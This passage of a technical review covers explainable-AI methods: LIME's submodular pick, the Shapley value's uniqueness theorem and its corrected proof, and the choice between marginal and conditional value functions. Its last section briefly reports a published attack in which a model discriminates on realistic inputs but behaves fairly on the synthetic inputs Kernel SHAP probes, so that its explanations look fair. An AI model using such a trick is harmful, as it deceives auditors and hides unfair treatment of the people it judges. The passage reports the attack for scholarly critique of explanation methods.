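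The pick problem is hard because it includes max k-cover as a special case. Max k-cover is the task of choosing $k$ groups from a collection of overlapping groups so that together they contain as many different items as possible. The two problems match when the weights in every column of $W$ add up to 1, because every feature then has an importance of 1 and the best selection shows the most different features. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved that no efficient algorithm for max k-cover can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum unless P = NP. Another efficient algorithm might do better than the greedy one on particular data, but it could not guarantee a larger share in general.

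Picking more explanations is a simpler way to get a stronger guarantee. The gap shrinks by the same factor with each pick, so ten greedy picks reach at least 89% of the best coverage that five explanations could achieve. All of these percentages refer to the coverage score. They do not measure how much a reader will understand about the model, which depends on whether coverage captures the right thing.

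### The cost of explaining every candidate

Submodular pick needs an explanation for every candidate before it can choose any, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* calls a major challenge. Showing someone five explanations from a pool of 1,000 takes 1,000 runs of LIME. At the speeds Ribeiro and colleagues reported, this would take up to 50 minutes for their random forest (three seconds per explanation) and about a week for the Inception image network (ten minutes per explanation).

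Selecting the explanations is fast compared with running LIME, which takes most of the time. Choosing five explanations from 1,000 takes fewer than 5,000 evaluations of the coverage score. A version called lazy greedy usually needs far fewer, though it doesn't reduce the time spent running LIME. An explanation's gain can never rise as the selection grows, so its old gain is an upper limit on its new one. Lazy greedy therefore sorts the candidates by their old gains, highest first, and recalculates from the top. Once a candidate's new gain is higher than the old gains of all those below it, the algorithm can select that candidate without recalculating the rest.

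The released software saves time by explaining only a sample of the dataset. According to LIME's documentation, the default is to draw 1,000 inputs at random, explain each with up to ten features and return five of the explanations. Another setting explains the whole dataset. Even the default sample requires five million queries to the black box, because each explanation uses 5,000 perturbed copies of the input.

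Sampling also limits the guarantee to the inputs in the sample. If a model behaves strangely on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 from a very large dataset has a 37% chance of containing no such input. For behaviour that affects one input in 100, the chance is negligible.

Two runs can thus return different selections because they drew different candidates or because LIME's explanations vary between runs. Knab and colleagues note that when an explanation is unstable, its reader cannot tell which part of the process caused the change. Submodular pick makes the cause harder to trace, since a small change in the weights can change which candidate is picked first when two are nearly tied, and the first pick affects the gains of all the others.

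### Features used in opposite directions

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the selected explanations to be diverse and to represent the model's global behaviour. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) object that it is unclear how far the chosen predictions represent this behaviour. One reason for doubt is that $W$ contains absolute values, so a feature that raises one prediction and lowers another looks the same in both rows, and the second explanation counts as redundant.

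The sickness score (5 for either symptom alone, 2 for both) shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose LIME uses a very narrow kernel and each explanation lists only the symptoms a patient has. For a patient with both symptoms, fever and cough each get a weight of about −3. For a patient with only one symptom, that symptom gets +5. In $W$, the rows for patients with both symptoms, fever alone and cough alone become (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). The patient with both symptoms covers both columns, so the greedy algorithm picks that patient first. A reader with a budget of one would conclude that both symptoms lower the score. A second pick might correct this, but none of the remaining patients adds any coverage, so it could just as well be another patient with both symptoms.

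One fix would be to give each feature two columns, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. The score would still be submodular, and the guarantee would still hold. But a positive weight must first mean the same thing in every explanation. By default, the software explains each prediction relative to the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the newsgroup example, a word that always counts towards atheism would therefore get a positive weight in posts that the model classifies as atheism and a negative weight in posts that it classifies as Christianity.

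Van der Linden and colleagues also point out that a word found in documents of many classes gets a high importance whichever classes its weights support. They propose multiplying the importance by a factor that is close to 1 when a feature's weights are concentrated in one class and close to 0 when they are spread over many. This would stop such words from dominating the ranking, but submodular pick would still not be made to show both directions, because a feature counts as covered after its first appearance.

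### Common words and rare behaviour

The importance formula assumes that a feature matters more if it appears in more explanations. Van der Linden and colleagues expect this to favour common words such as "the" and "and", whose many small weights can add up to a high importance. The strength of the effect depends on the exact formula. In the table below, a common word has a weight of 0.02 in 400 explanations, and a rare word has a weight of 0.5 in two.

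| How to compute importance | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the summed weights (Ribeiro and colleagues) | 2.83 | 1 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Average weight where the word appears (van der Linden and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The original formula ranks the common word well ahead, even though that word barely affects any single prediction. The other two formulas reverse the order. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) gives the second formula as a description of submodular pick, but it agrees with the original only when every weight is 0 or 1. The average also has a drawback, as van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge, because it is low for a word that decides predictions for one class but has little effect elsewhere.

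Adding up weights from different explanations is questionable. Van der Linden and colleagues note that a weight's size depends partly on the number of features in the explanation and on the prediction that the weights must add up to. A weight of 0.1 may be the largest in one explanation and the smallest in another.

The method covers rare behaviour better in some datasets than in others. The loan model, for example, uses age only for applicants under 21. If age has a weight of 1 in three explanations out of 1,000, its importance is 1.73, while income, with the same weight in all 1,000, has an importance of 31.6. In a table with few columns, the second pick may still be an explanation that includes age, because the first has already covered the common features. Text can have thousands of words as features, and five explanations of ten words each can show at most 50 of them, so rare words are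 more likely to be left out.

The square root can also cause the opposite problem, where submodular pick selects an eccentric document because its words are unusual. If a document's explanation has ten words found in no other explanation, each with a weight of 0.1, those words contribute 10 × √0.1 = 3.16 to the coverage. A single word with a weight of 0.1 in each of 100 explanations contributes the same amount.

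The method cannot detect rare behaviour that involves common features. If a model treats a high income as a warning sign for a small group of applicants, the selected explanations probably already include income, so its presence in these applicants' explanations does not make them more likely to be picked.

### Small weights and uncounted inputs

A feature counts as covered if its weight is above zero, however small. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.4 in 50 explanations, which gives it an importance of 4.47. If the word is not yet covered, selecting another explanation that gives it a weight of 0.001 adds the full 4.47 to the score. The reader sees a word with almost no effect and has no reason to think that it matters elsewhere. Multiplying each feature's importance by its largest weight in the selected explanations would avoid this, and the score would remain submodular.

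This weakness is most serious when explanations are not sparse. If a table has eight columns and LIME may use ten features, nearly every weight will be non-zero. The first pick then covers every feature, and the rest of the selection is arbitrary. By default, the software divides each column into ranges, which helps because "age below 25" and "age above 60" then count as separate features. Using Shapley values instead of LIME's weights would cause the same problem, because Shapley values are rarely exactly zero. The user would first need to cut each explanation down to its few largest features.

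Coverage also does not measure how many inputs a selected explanation represents. In the example with words a to e, rows 2 and 5 have equal status in the selection, although b appears in four explanations and d and e in only one. A reader seeing only these two rows could not tell which was typical. Methods such as *ExplainReduce* instead select by data coverage, counting the inputs that the selected explanations predict well.

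*Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) compared how spread out the points selected by different methods were, using the average distance from each selected point to the nearest other selected point. In the features, the spread was 3.20 for submodular pick and 3.75 for random selection. Submodular pick had a slightly wider spread in the explanations (0.63 against 0.60) and the predictions (4.38 against 3.87). A wide spread does not make a selection representative, since a handful of outliers would score very well. But the result fits the design of submodular pick, which ignores the feature values themselves.

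Raising the budget would show more of the model, but *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the model may become harder to understand as the number of explanations grows. The survey illustrates the method with six picked explanations for a classifier of iris flowers, and describes such a selection as a small sample of the model's global behaviour.

### The problem with images

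The importance formula works only if each column of $W$ means the same thing in every row. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but the seventh patch of one photograph may be sky and the seventh patch of another a dog's ear, so adding up their weights would be meaningless. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as their colour histograms, which record how much of each colour a patch contains, but left this to future work. The documentation of LIME's software suggests that the problem remained in the software, because its image explanations can draw the highlighted patches but lack the list of named features from which submodular pick builds the matrix.

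Ahern and colleagues found a case in which the columns do line up. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which every image has 28 × 28 pixels and the digit fills roughly the same part of the frame. A pixel position can therefore serve as a feature across all the images. Their method, NormLIME, gives feature $j$ the score

$$S_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i} |w_{ij}| \cdot \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|},$$

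where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$, and $n_j$ is the number of explanations that use the feature. The fraction is the feature's share of the total weight in that explanation. In an explanation with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the two features contribute 0.32 and 0.02. Including the share partly corrects for explanations whose weights are all large or all small, and dividing by $n_j$ removes the advantage of appearing often.

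Ahern and colleagues compute these scores separately for each class, which gives, for example, a map of the pixels that matter for recognising a 3. The map summarises many explanations in one picture but does not select any predictions to show. It also depends on the digits appearing in the same place in each image. In ordinary photographs a dog can appear anywhere, so a pixel position has no consistent meaning.

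## SHAP's unified framework and the Shapley value

Submodular pick uses whatever attributions it is given, but Lundberg and Lee asked what the attributions should be. They listed properties that an explanation of LIME's form should have and argued that only one set of attributions satisfies them all.

### The additive form and its six members

An additive feature attribution method explains a prediction with a function of on/off switches:

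$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i .$$

The switches $z'_i$ work as in LIME, and $M$ is the number of features. The attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$, and the base value $\phi_0$ is the output when every switch is off.

Most black boxes can't accept an input with a feature missing, so a method also needs a value function, which gives an output $v(S)$ for each coalition $S$ of present features. For the sickness score, $v$ is 0 for neither symptom, 5 for either one alone and 2 for both. LIME and the five other methods in the class differ in how they define an absent feature and how they compute the attributions.

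| Method | What "absent" means | Where the attributions come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | The word is gone, or the patch is grey | A weighted linear regression |
| DeepLIFT | The input has a reference value | Rules that pass credit backwards through a neural network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | As in DeepLIFT, with every neuron's reference activation at zero | Similar backward rules |
| Shapley regression values | The model never had the feature in training | Shapley values over retrained models |
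| Shapley sampling values | The feature varies as it does in the training data | Shapley values from a sample of cases |
| Quantitative input influence | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input that the user chooses as typical and uninformative. If a network outputs 0.9 for an image and 0.2 for the reference, DeepLIFT divides the difference of 0.7 among the pixels. The explanation has the additive form, with 0.2 as the base value.

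Shapley regression values require a separate model for every subset of features, or about a million models for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee describe the method as dividing a prediction among the features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that Lipovetsky and Conklin, who proposed the method in 2001, instead divided a regression's $R^2$. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that the regression explains, so it describes the whole model rather than its prediction for one input.

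The six methods in the class are less varied than they appear. Three already used Shapley values, and layer-wise relevance propagation is a special case of DeepLIFT, so the new connection was from Shapley values to LIME and DeepLIFT. In a university lecture, Lee (2022) credited SHAP with popularising Shapley values in machine learning and listed uses of them from 2001, 2009 and 2016. Any list of numbers fits the additive form, so an argument for one particular list has to rest on further requirements.

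### Three properties

Local accuracy requires the explanation to match the model's output for the input it explains:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i ,$$

where $x'_i$ is the switch for feature $i$ in the original input. LIME can fail this test. With equal weights, its surrogate for the sickness score gives the patient with both symptoms 4 instead of 2.

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input get zero attribution, so if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$. For example, the word "terrible" gets no credit in a review that doesn't contain it. All six methods meet this requirement, and it has no effect when every feature is present, as in a complete table.

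Consistency compares two models, $f$ and $f'$, with value functions $v$ and $v'$. If feature $i$ contributes at least as much in $f'$ as in $f$, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in $f'$. In symbols, if

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of a method that fails this test. The example uses two decision trees that score a patient on fever and cough.

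| Symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| fever only | 0 | 0 |
| cough only | 0 | 10 |
| both | 80 | 90 |

If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average output is 20 for model A and 25 for model B. The Saabas method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output when the tree splits on it. Model A's tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Model B's tree splits on cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in model B than in model A, but its Saabas attribution is lower, 25 instead of 40. With the same averages as the value function, cough's Shapley value is 30 in model A and 35 in model B.

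### The Shapley formula and two divisions

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. For features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The sum runs over every coalition that excludes feature $i$. The bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in output when it joins that coalition.

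The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the features before $i$ and $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those after it, out of $M!$ orders. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders.

Fever and cough can be added to the sickness score in only two orders. Fever raises the score by 5 if it comes first and lowers it by 3 if it comes second, so its average contribution is +1. The same holds for cough. With a base value of 0, the two attributions of 1 add up to the patient's score of 2.

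Lundberg and Lee used a second game in which three men answer quiz questions. The group receives one dollar for each question its best member gets right. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the group earns $5.

| Order of arrival | Man with 5 | Man with 4 | Man with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
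| 0, 4, 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For the best player, the empty coalition has a weight of 2/6, each coalition of one other man has 1/6, and the coalition of both has 2/6. His share is (2×5 + 1×1 + 1×5 + 2×1)/6 = 3. In effect, the top two men split the first four dollars, which either could have earned, and the best player keeps the fifth.

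### Why only one division qualifies

The case for the Shapley value rests on a uniqueness theorem. Shapley's own version uses four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) summarises:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the total payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who always contribute the same amount get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a player who never contributes anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.

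In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young replaced the dummy and linearity axioms with a single requirement, monotonicity, which is the game-theoretic form of consistency. He proved that the Shapley value is the only division that is efficient, symmetric and monotonic.

The sickness score illustrates the argument. It equals the sum of three parts: 5 points for having a fever, 5 points for having a cough, and −8 points for having both. Any value function can be split this way into parts, each of which contributes only when every feature in a particular group is present.

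Consistency implies that a feature's attribution depends only on its own marginal contributions. If these contributions are the same in two models, neither model's attribution for the feature can be lower than the other's, so the two are equal. Removing the 5 points for cough changes none of fever's contributions, so fever's attribution must stay the same. The smaller game that remains has 5 points for fever and −8 for the pair, for a total of −3.

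In that smaller game, removing the 5 points for fever leaves cough's attribution unchanged. Only the −8 for the pair remains, and the two symptoms are then interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them −4. Cough therefore also gets −4 in the smaller game, and since the total there is −3, fever gets 1. Fever's attribution is also 1 in the full game, and by symmetry so is cough's. Each step allows only one division, and Young's proof extends this reasoning to any number of features.

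### The missing symmetry requirement

Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out the Shapley value. They left out symmetry because, they said, it follows from consistency. But the even split of the −8 points in the argument above depends on symmetry and does not follow from consistency.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. Suppose an explanation always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution at that point. The contributions add up to the output, so local accuracy holds. Absent features get zero by definition. Consistency holds as well, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, and if all of a feature's contributions rise or stay the same, so does that one.

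Suppose two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. If feature 2 always comes first, it gets 1 and feature 1 gets 2. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. The fixed order meets all three of the original properties but gives a different answer, so those properties don't determine a unique one. According to van Batenburg, the error in the original proof is a step that swaps the two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

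An online commentary, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, found the same error and showed that any weighted average of the orders also meets the three properties. In its example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate is 10% with no information and 98% once the analyst knows that the worker has a fever, a positive nasal swab and no dry cough. In the commentary's made-up estimates for every subset of this evidence, fever adds 10 percentage points if the swab result is unknown, but only 3 to 5 points once it is known.

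| Evidence | All six orders count equally (Shapley) | Swab always comes last |
|---|---|---|
| No dry cough | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Fever | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Positive swab | +0.84 | +0.83 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If clinics always check for fever before taking a swab, the right-hand column shows what the fever check contributes in practice. Symmetry rules that column out, but according to the commentary it probably shouldn't always do so. In a business, the order of recruitment hardly matters once one subtracts the cost of recruiting each person from the profit. The cost of a medical test is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so one can't subtract the cost in the same way. Equal weights still seem a sensible default when nothing is known about the order, for instance when debugging a model.

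The correction affects two other claims. The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order changes with the tree, not because it uses a single order, as Lundberg and colleagues say. A single order is consistent if it stays the same for every model. With fever first in both trees, cough's attribution rises from 40 to 45, as it should. Lundberg and Lee also infer that DeepLIFT must violate consistency, since it satisfies local accuracy and missingness but does not give Shapley values. With symmetry restored as a separate requirement, DeepLIFT might violate symmetry instead.

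### Repairing the printed theorem

The formula in Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 contains a further mistake. It adds up

$$\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

over coalitions $S$ of the features present in the input. The bracket measures the effect of removing feature $i$ from a coalition that contains it, but the weight is the one for a coalition that feature $i$ has yet to join. For the sickness score, the coalition of both symptoms would need the factorial of −1, which doesn't exist.

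van Batenburg shows that the formula can also give a wrong answer without breaking down. In this example there are three features, and the third is absent from the input. The output is 2 when exactly the first two features are present, 0 when none are, and 1 otherwise. The printed formula gives the first two features 0.5 each, for a total of 1 instead of 2. The repair has two parts. For coalitions that contain feature $i$, the weight should be

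$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(m-|S|)!}{m!},$$

and $m$ should count only the features present in the input, here two. Each feature then gets 1. When every feature is present, this is the same as the formula over coalitions without $i$, which Lundberg and colleagues printed correctly in 2018. The COVID-19 commentary reports that the authors' list of errata treats the original as a typo.

The theorem also has to fix the base value $\phi_0$ at $v(\varnothing)$, the output for the empty coalition. Otherwise, setting $\phi_0$ equal to the prediction and giving every feature zero would explain nothing but still satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and even symmetry.

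Finally, symmetry should apply only to features that are present. Suppose two features are interchangeable, each alone gives an output of 1, and the input contains only the first. Missingness assigns zero to the absent feature. If symmetry applied to both, the present feature would also get zero, and the attributions would not account for the output of 1. van Batenburg therefore restricts both symmetry and consistency to the present features, and proves that the Shapley value is then the only explanation that meets all four requirements.

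### What the axioms leave open

The corrected theorem determines how to divide the output once $v(S)$ is defined for every coalition, but it doesn't determine how to define $v(S)$. For a regression's $R^2$, the natural choice is to fit the regression using only the columns in $S$. For a single prediction from a model with 20 features, there are 1,048,576 coalitions, and only the full set corresponds to the actual prediction. The other values depend on what it means for a feature to be absent.

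This choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. In the sickness score, each symptom gets 1 if an absent symptom means that the patient is free of it. Suppose instead that it means the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has it, and that the four kinds of patient are equally common. The base value is then the average score, 3. Learning of one symptom raises the expected score to 3.5, and learning of both lowers it to 2. Each symptom now gets (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5. Both divisions satisfy every axiom, but they differ because the first is relative to a healthy patient and the second to an average one.

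*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) concludes that the axioms offer little theoretical justification for using Shapley values to explain models, because they govern only how to combine the coalitions' values and can't correct a poor choice of those values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly say that the value function $v$ is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and they want authors to report it alongside their results. This seems right, but the theorem is still useful because it implies that two analysts who disagree about the attributions must disagree about $v$ or the axioms.

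### Whether attributions should add up to the output

*Beyond Shapley Values* singles out efficiency as the one axiom that matters for explaining models, because it ties the attributions to the quantity people want explained. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk at 30% against a base value of 10%, efficient attributions add up to the 20-point difference, in the same units as the prediction, and a reader can check the sum. Without this requirement, someone could double every attribution and the explanation would look just as good.

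But one reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper found local accuracy "too restrictive", and there are established alternatives that do without it. The best known is the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{M-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Suppose a model outputs 12 if a patient has all three of certain symptoms and 0 otherwise. Each symptom changes the output in only one of the four coalitions it can join, so its Banzhaf value is 3. The three values add up to 9, which leaves 3 of the 12 points unattributed. The Shapley value gives each symptom 4, for a total of 12.

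The Banzhaf value belongs to the semivalues, a family of divisions that keep symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom and whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) notes that no two semivalues have the same total in every game, so the Shapley value is the only one whose total always matches the output. *WeightedSHAP* drops the requirement that they match because contributions to large coalitions can carry more signal, while averaging over several sizes reduces the estimation error. Shapley's weights do not necessarily give the best balance between signal and estimation error.

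For someone who only wants to know which features matter most, the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley values may make little difference. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) observes that the two often rank features similarly. In the COVID-19 example, the Banzhaf values are 0.84 for the swab, 0.07 for the fever and −0.035 for the missing cough. They add up to 0.875 instead of 0.88, but they rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values.

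Contributions that cancel out can also add up to a correct total. Another reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper described a filter in an image network that outputs zero because the image doesn't match its pattern well enough. A person might say that no pixel mattered, but Shapley values can still credit the pixels that resemble the pattern and penalise the rest. For example, if one patch alone would raise the output to 1 and a second patch brings it back to 0, they get +0.5 and −0.5. These values describe how the filter behaves, but not everyone would call that importance.

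In the sickness score, the +1 for fever combines 5 points for the fever itself with half of the −8 for having both symptoms, so it can be positive even though the score would rise if the fever went away. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values keep the same total but report the effect of each pair of features separately. For this patient, the values are +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for the combination. These add up to 2, and they also reproduce every row of the original table. However, the explanation is longer, since a model with 20 features has 190 pairs.

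## What it means to remove a feature from a prediction

Before computing a Shapley value, an analyst has to choose the value function $v(S)$. A loan model that takes age, income and past debts needs a number for each, so its output "without the income" depends on what the analyst uses in place of the income.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Let $x_S$ be the input's own values for the features in coalition $S$, and let $\bar S$ be the absent features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define three rules. The baseline rule takes the absent values from one fixed reference input $b$:

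$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

LIME's grey image patch is a choice of this kind. The marginal rule draws the absent values from the data without regard to the present ones, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional rule averages only over cases that share the present values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Suppose the applicant is 20 and the coalition contains only age. The marginal rule fills in income and debt with values from applicants of every age, while the conditional rule uses values from other 20-year-olds.

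Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent. For a linear model, the marginal rule also matches a baseline that sets every feature to its average. Otherwise the three rules generally give different attributions.

The names vary between papers. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a rule that follows the causal links between features.

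Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional rule. They then approximate these values by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal rule. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can use a baseline of averages. Two analysts can therefore report different quantities as "SHAP values" for the same prediction. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) note in *RelShap* that Kernel SHAP, the framework's method for arbitrary models, uses the marginal rule by default.

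### A feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which the choice matters. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The first feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is a copy of it. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the table adds a baseline of (0, 0) for comparison.

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
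|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with no features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v$ with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The rules differ only in the row for $x_2$. Under the marginal rule, knowing $x_2$ does not change the distribution of $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises to 1. Each feature then adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.25.

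The conditional rule thus credits a feature that the model never uses. The dummy axiom still holds, because it applies to $v$, and the second feature does contribute to the conditional $v$. Janzing and colleagues reply that people who want an explanation care whether $f$ depends on the feature.

The marginal rule has its own difficulty, because it can give very different explanations for two models that agree on every input that can occur. The model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ on both possible inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its marginal attributions at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5, because the rule also runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attributions are still 0.25 and 0.25. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises baseline and marginal methods more generally for putting too much emphasis on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

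### Linear models

The attributions are easy to derive for a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $b$ is now the intercept. Under the marginal rule, every absent feature contributes its average:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\, \mathbb{E}[x_j].$$

When feature $i$ joins, its own value replaces its average and nothing else changes. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is the average over all of them:

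$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big).$$

The base value is the output with no features present,

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing) = b + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j].$$

Lundberg and Lee print $\phi_0 = b$ instead, which is right only if the terms $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$ add up to zero. For example, if $f = 10 + 2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 4 and $x_2$ averages 1, the input (6, 0) gives an output of 22. The attributions are 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 and 3 × (0 − 1) = −3, and the base value is 10 + 8 + 3 = 21. The three values add up to 22, as local accuracy requires. With the printed base value of 10, the total would be 11. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the correct base value.

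Under this formula, a feature with a large weight gets zero attribution if its value is average. Two features that the model treats identically can also get different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the model $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If 2 is common for one feature and rare for the other, the two features get unequal attributions at the input (2, 2), which Sundararajan and Najmi count as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, because the rarer value contributes more to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

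Under the conditional rule, correlation adds another term. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives

$$\phi_1 = w_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_2x_1 - w_1x_2).$$

If the model ignores the first feature, so that $w_1 = 0$, that feature's attribution is still $\rho w_2x_1/2$. When the correlation is 1, this is the even split from the example with the copied coin.

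### The case against conditioning

Janzing and colleagues separate the features of a real person from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Income and education are linked in the world, but a user can type in any income next to any education. The inputs are the causes of the output, and to find the effect of one cause, an experimenter sets it and leaves the others alone. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes such a setting as $do(\cdot)$, and here

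$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal rule. On this view, the approximation in the SHAP software is already the correct quantity, and trying to improve it with better conditional estimates makes it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional attributions can look strange. In one example, the model is $100x + y$, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising $y$ always raises the output by 1, but $y$ gets an attribution of about −8 when it is 1 and about +16 when it is 0. A reader would probably conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output. The attributions have these signs because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so learning that $y$ is 0 reveals that the output is high.

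They also argue that conditional attributions fail linearity, but their example doesn't establish this. They explain two models with one feature each, then explain the models' sum with two features. If all three explanations use both features, the attributions add up exactly (11.25 + 2 = 13.25 for $y$), because conditional expectations are additive. The example does show that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists.

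*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, develops that point. Suppose a model multiplies two independent fair coins, A and B, and both come up 1. Each gets an attribution of 0.375. If the analyst adds a column C that copies B, then under the conditional rule A rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, even though neither the model nor the case has changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could report different numbers because only one of them listed a proxy for a sensitive feature.

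### The case against impossible inputs

Aas and colleagues instead ask what one would predict for this person if one knew only some of the features. The natural answer is the conditional expectation, because it has the smallest expected squared error. It takes into account what the known features imply about the unknown ones. For example, someone who knows that an applicant is 17 would not fill in the income of a 50-year-old.

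When features are correlated, the marginal rule produces unrealistic combinations of values. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal rule, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third column of a dataset is the product of the first two, and nearly every marginal fill breaks that relationship. Such cases are absent from the training data, so the model's output for them depends on how it extrapolates. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, adds that this output has little practical relevance.

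Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. Its designers built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem that better data or models can reduce, and misplaced causation as a flaw in the conditional rule itself. That seems too lenient toward the marginal rule, because the model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ fits its data perfectly and more data from the same source would not change its odd attributions.

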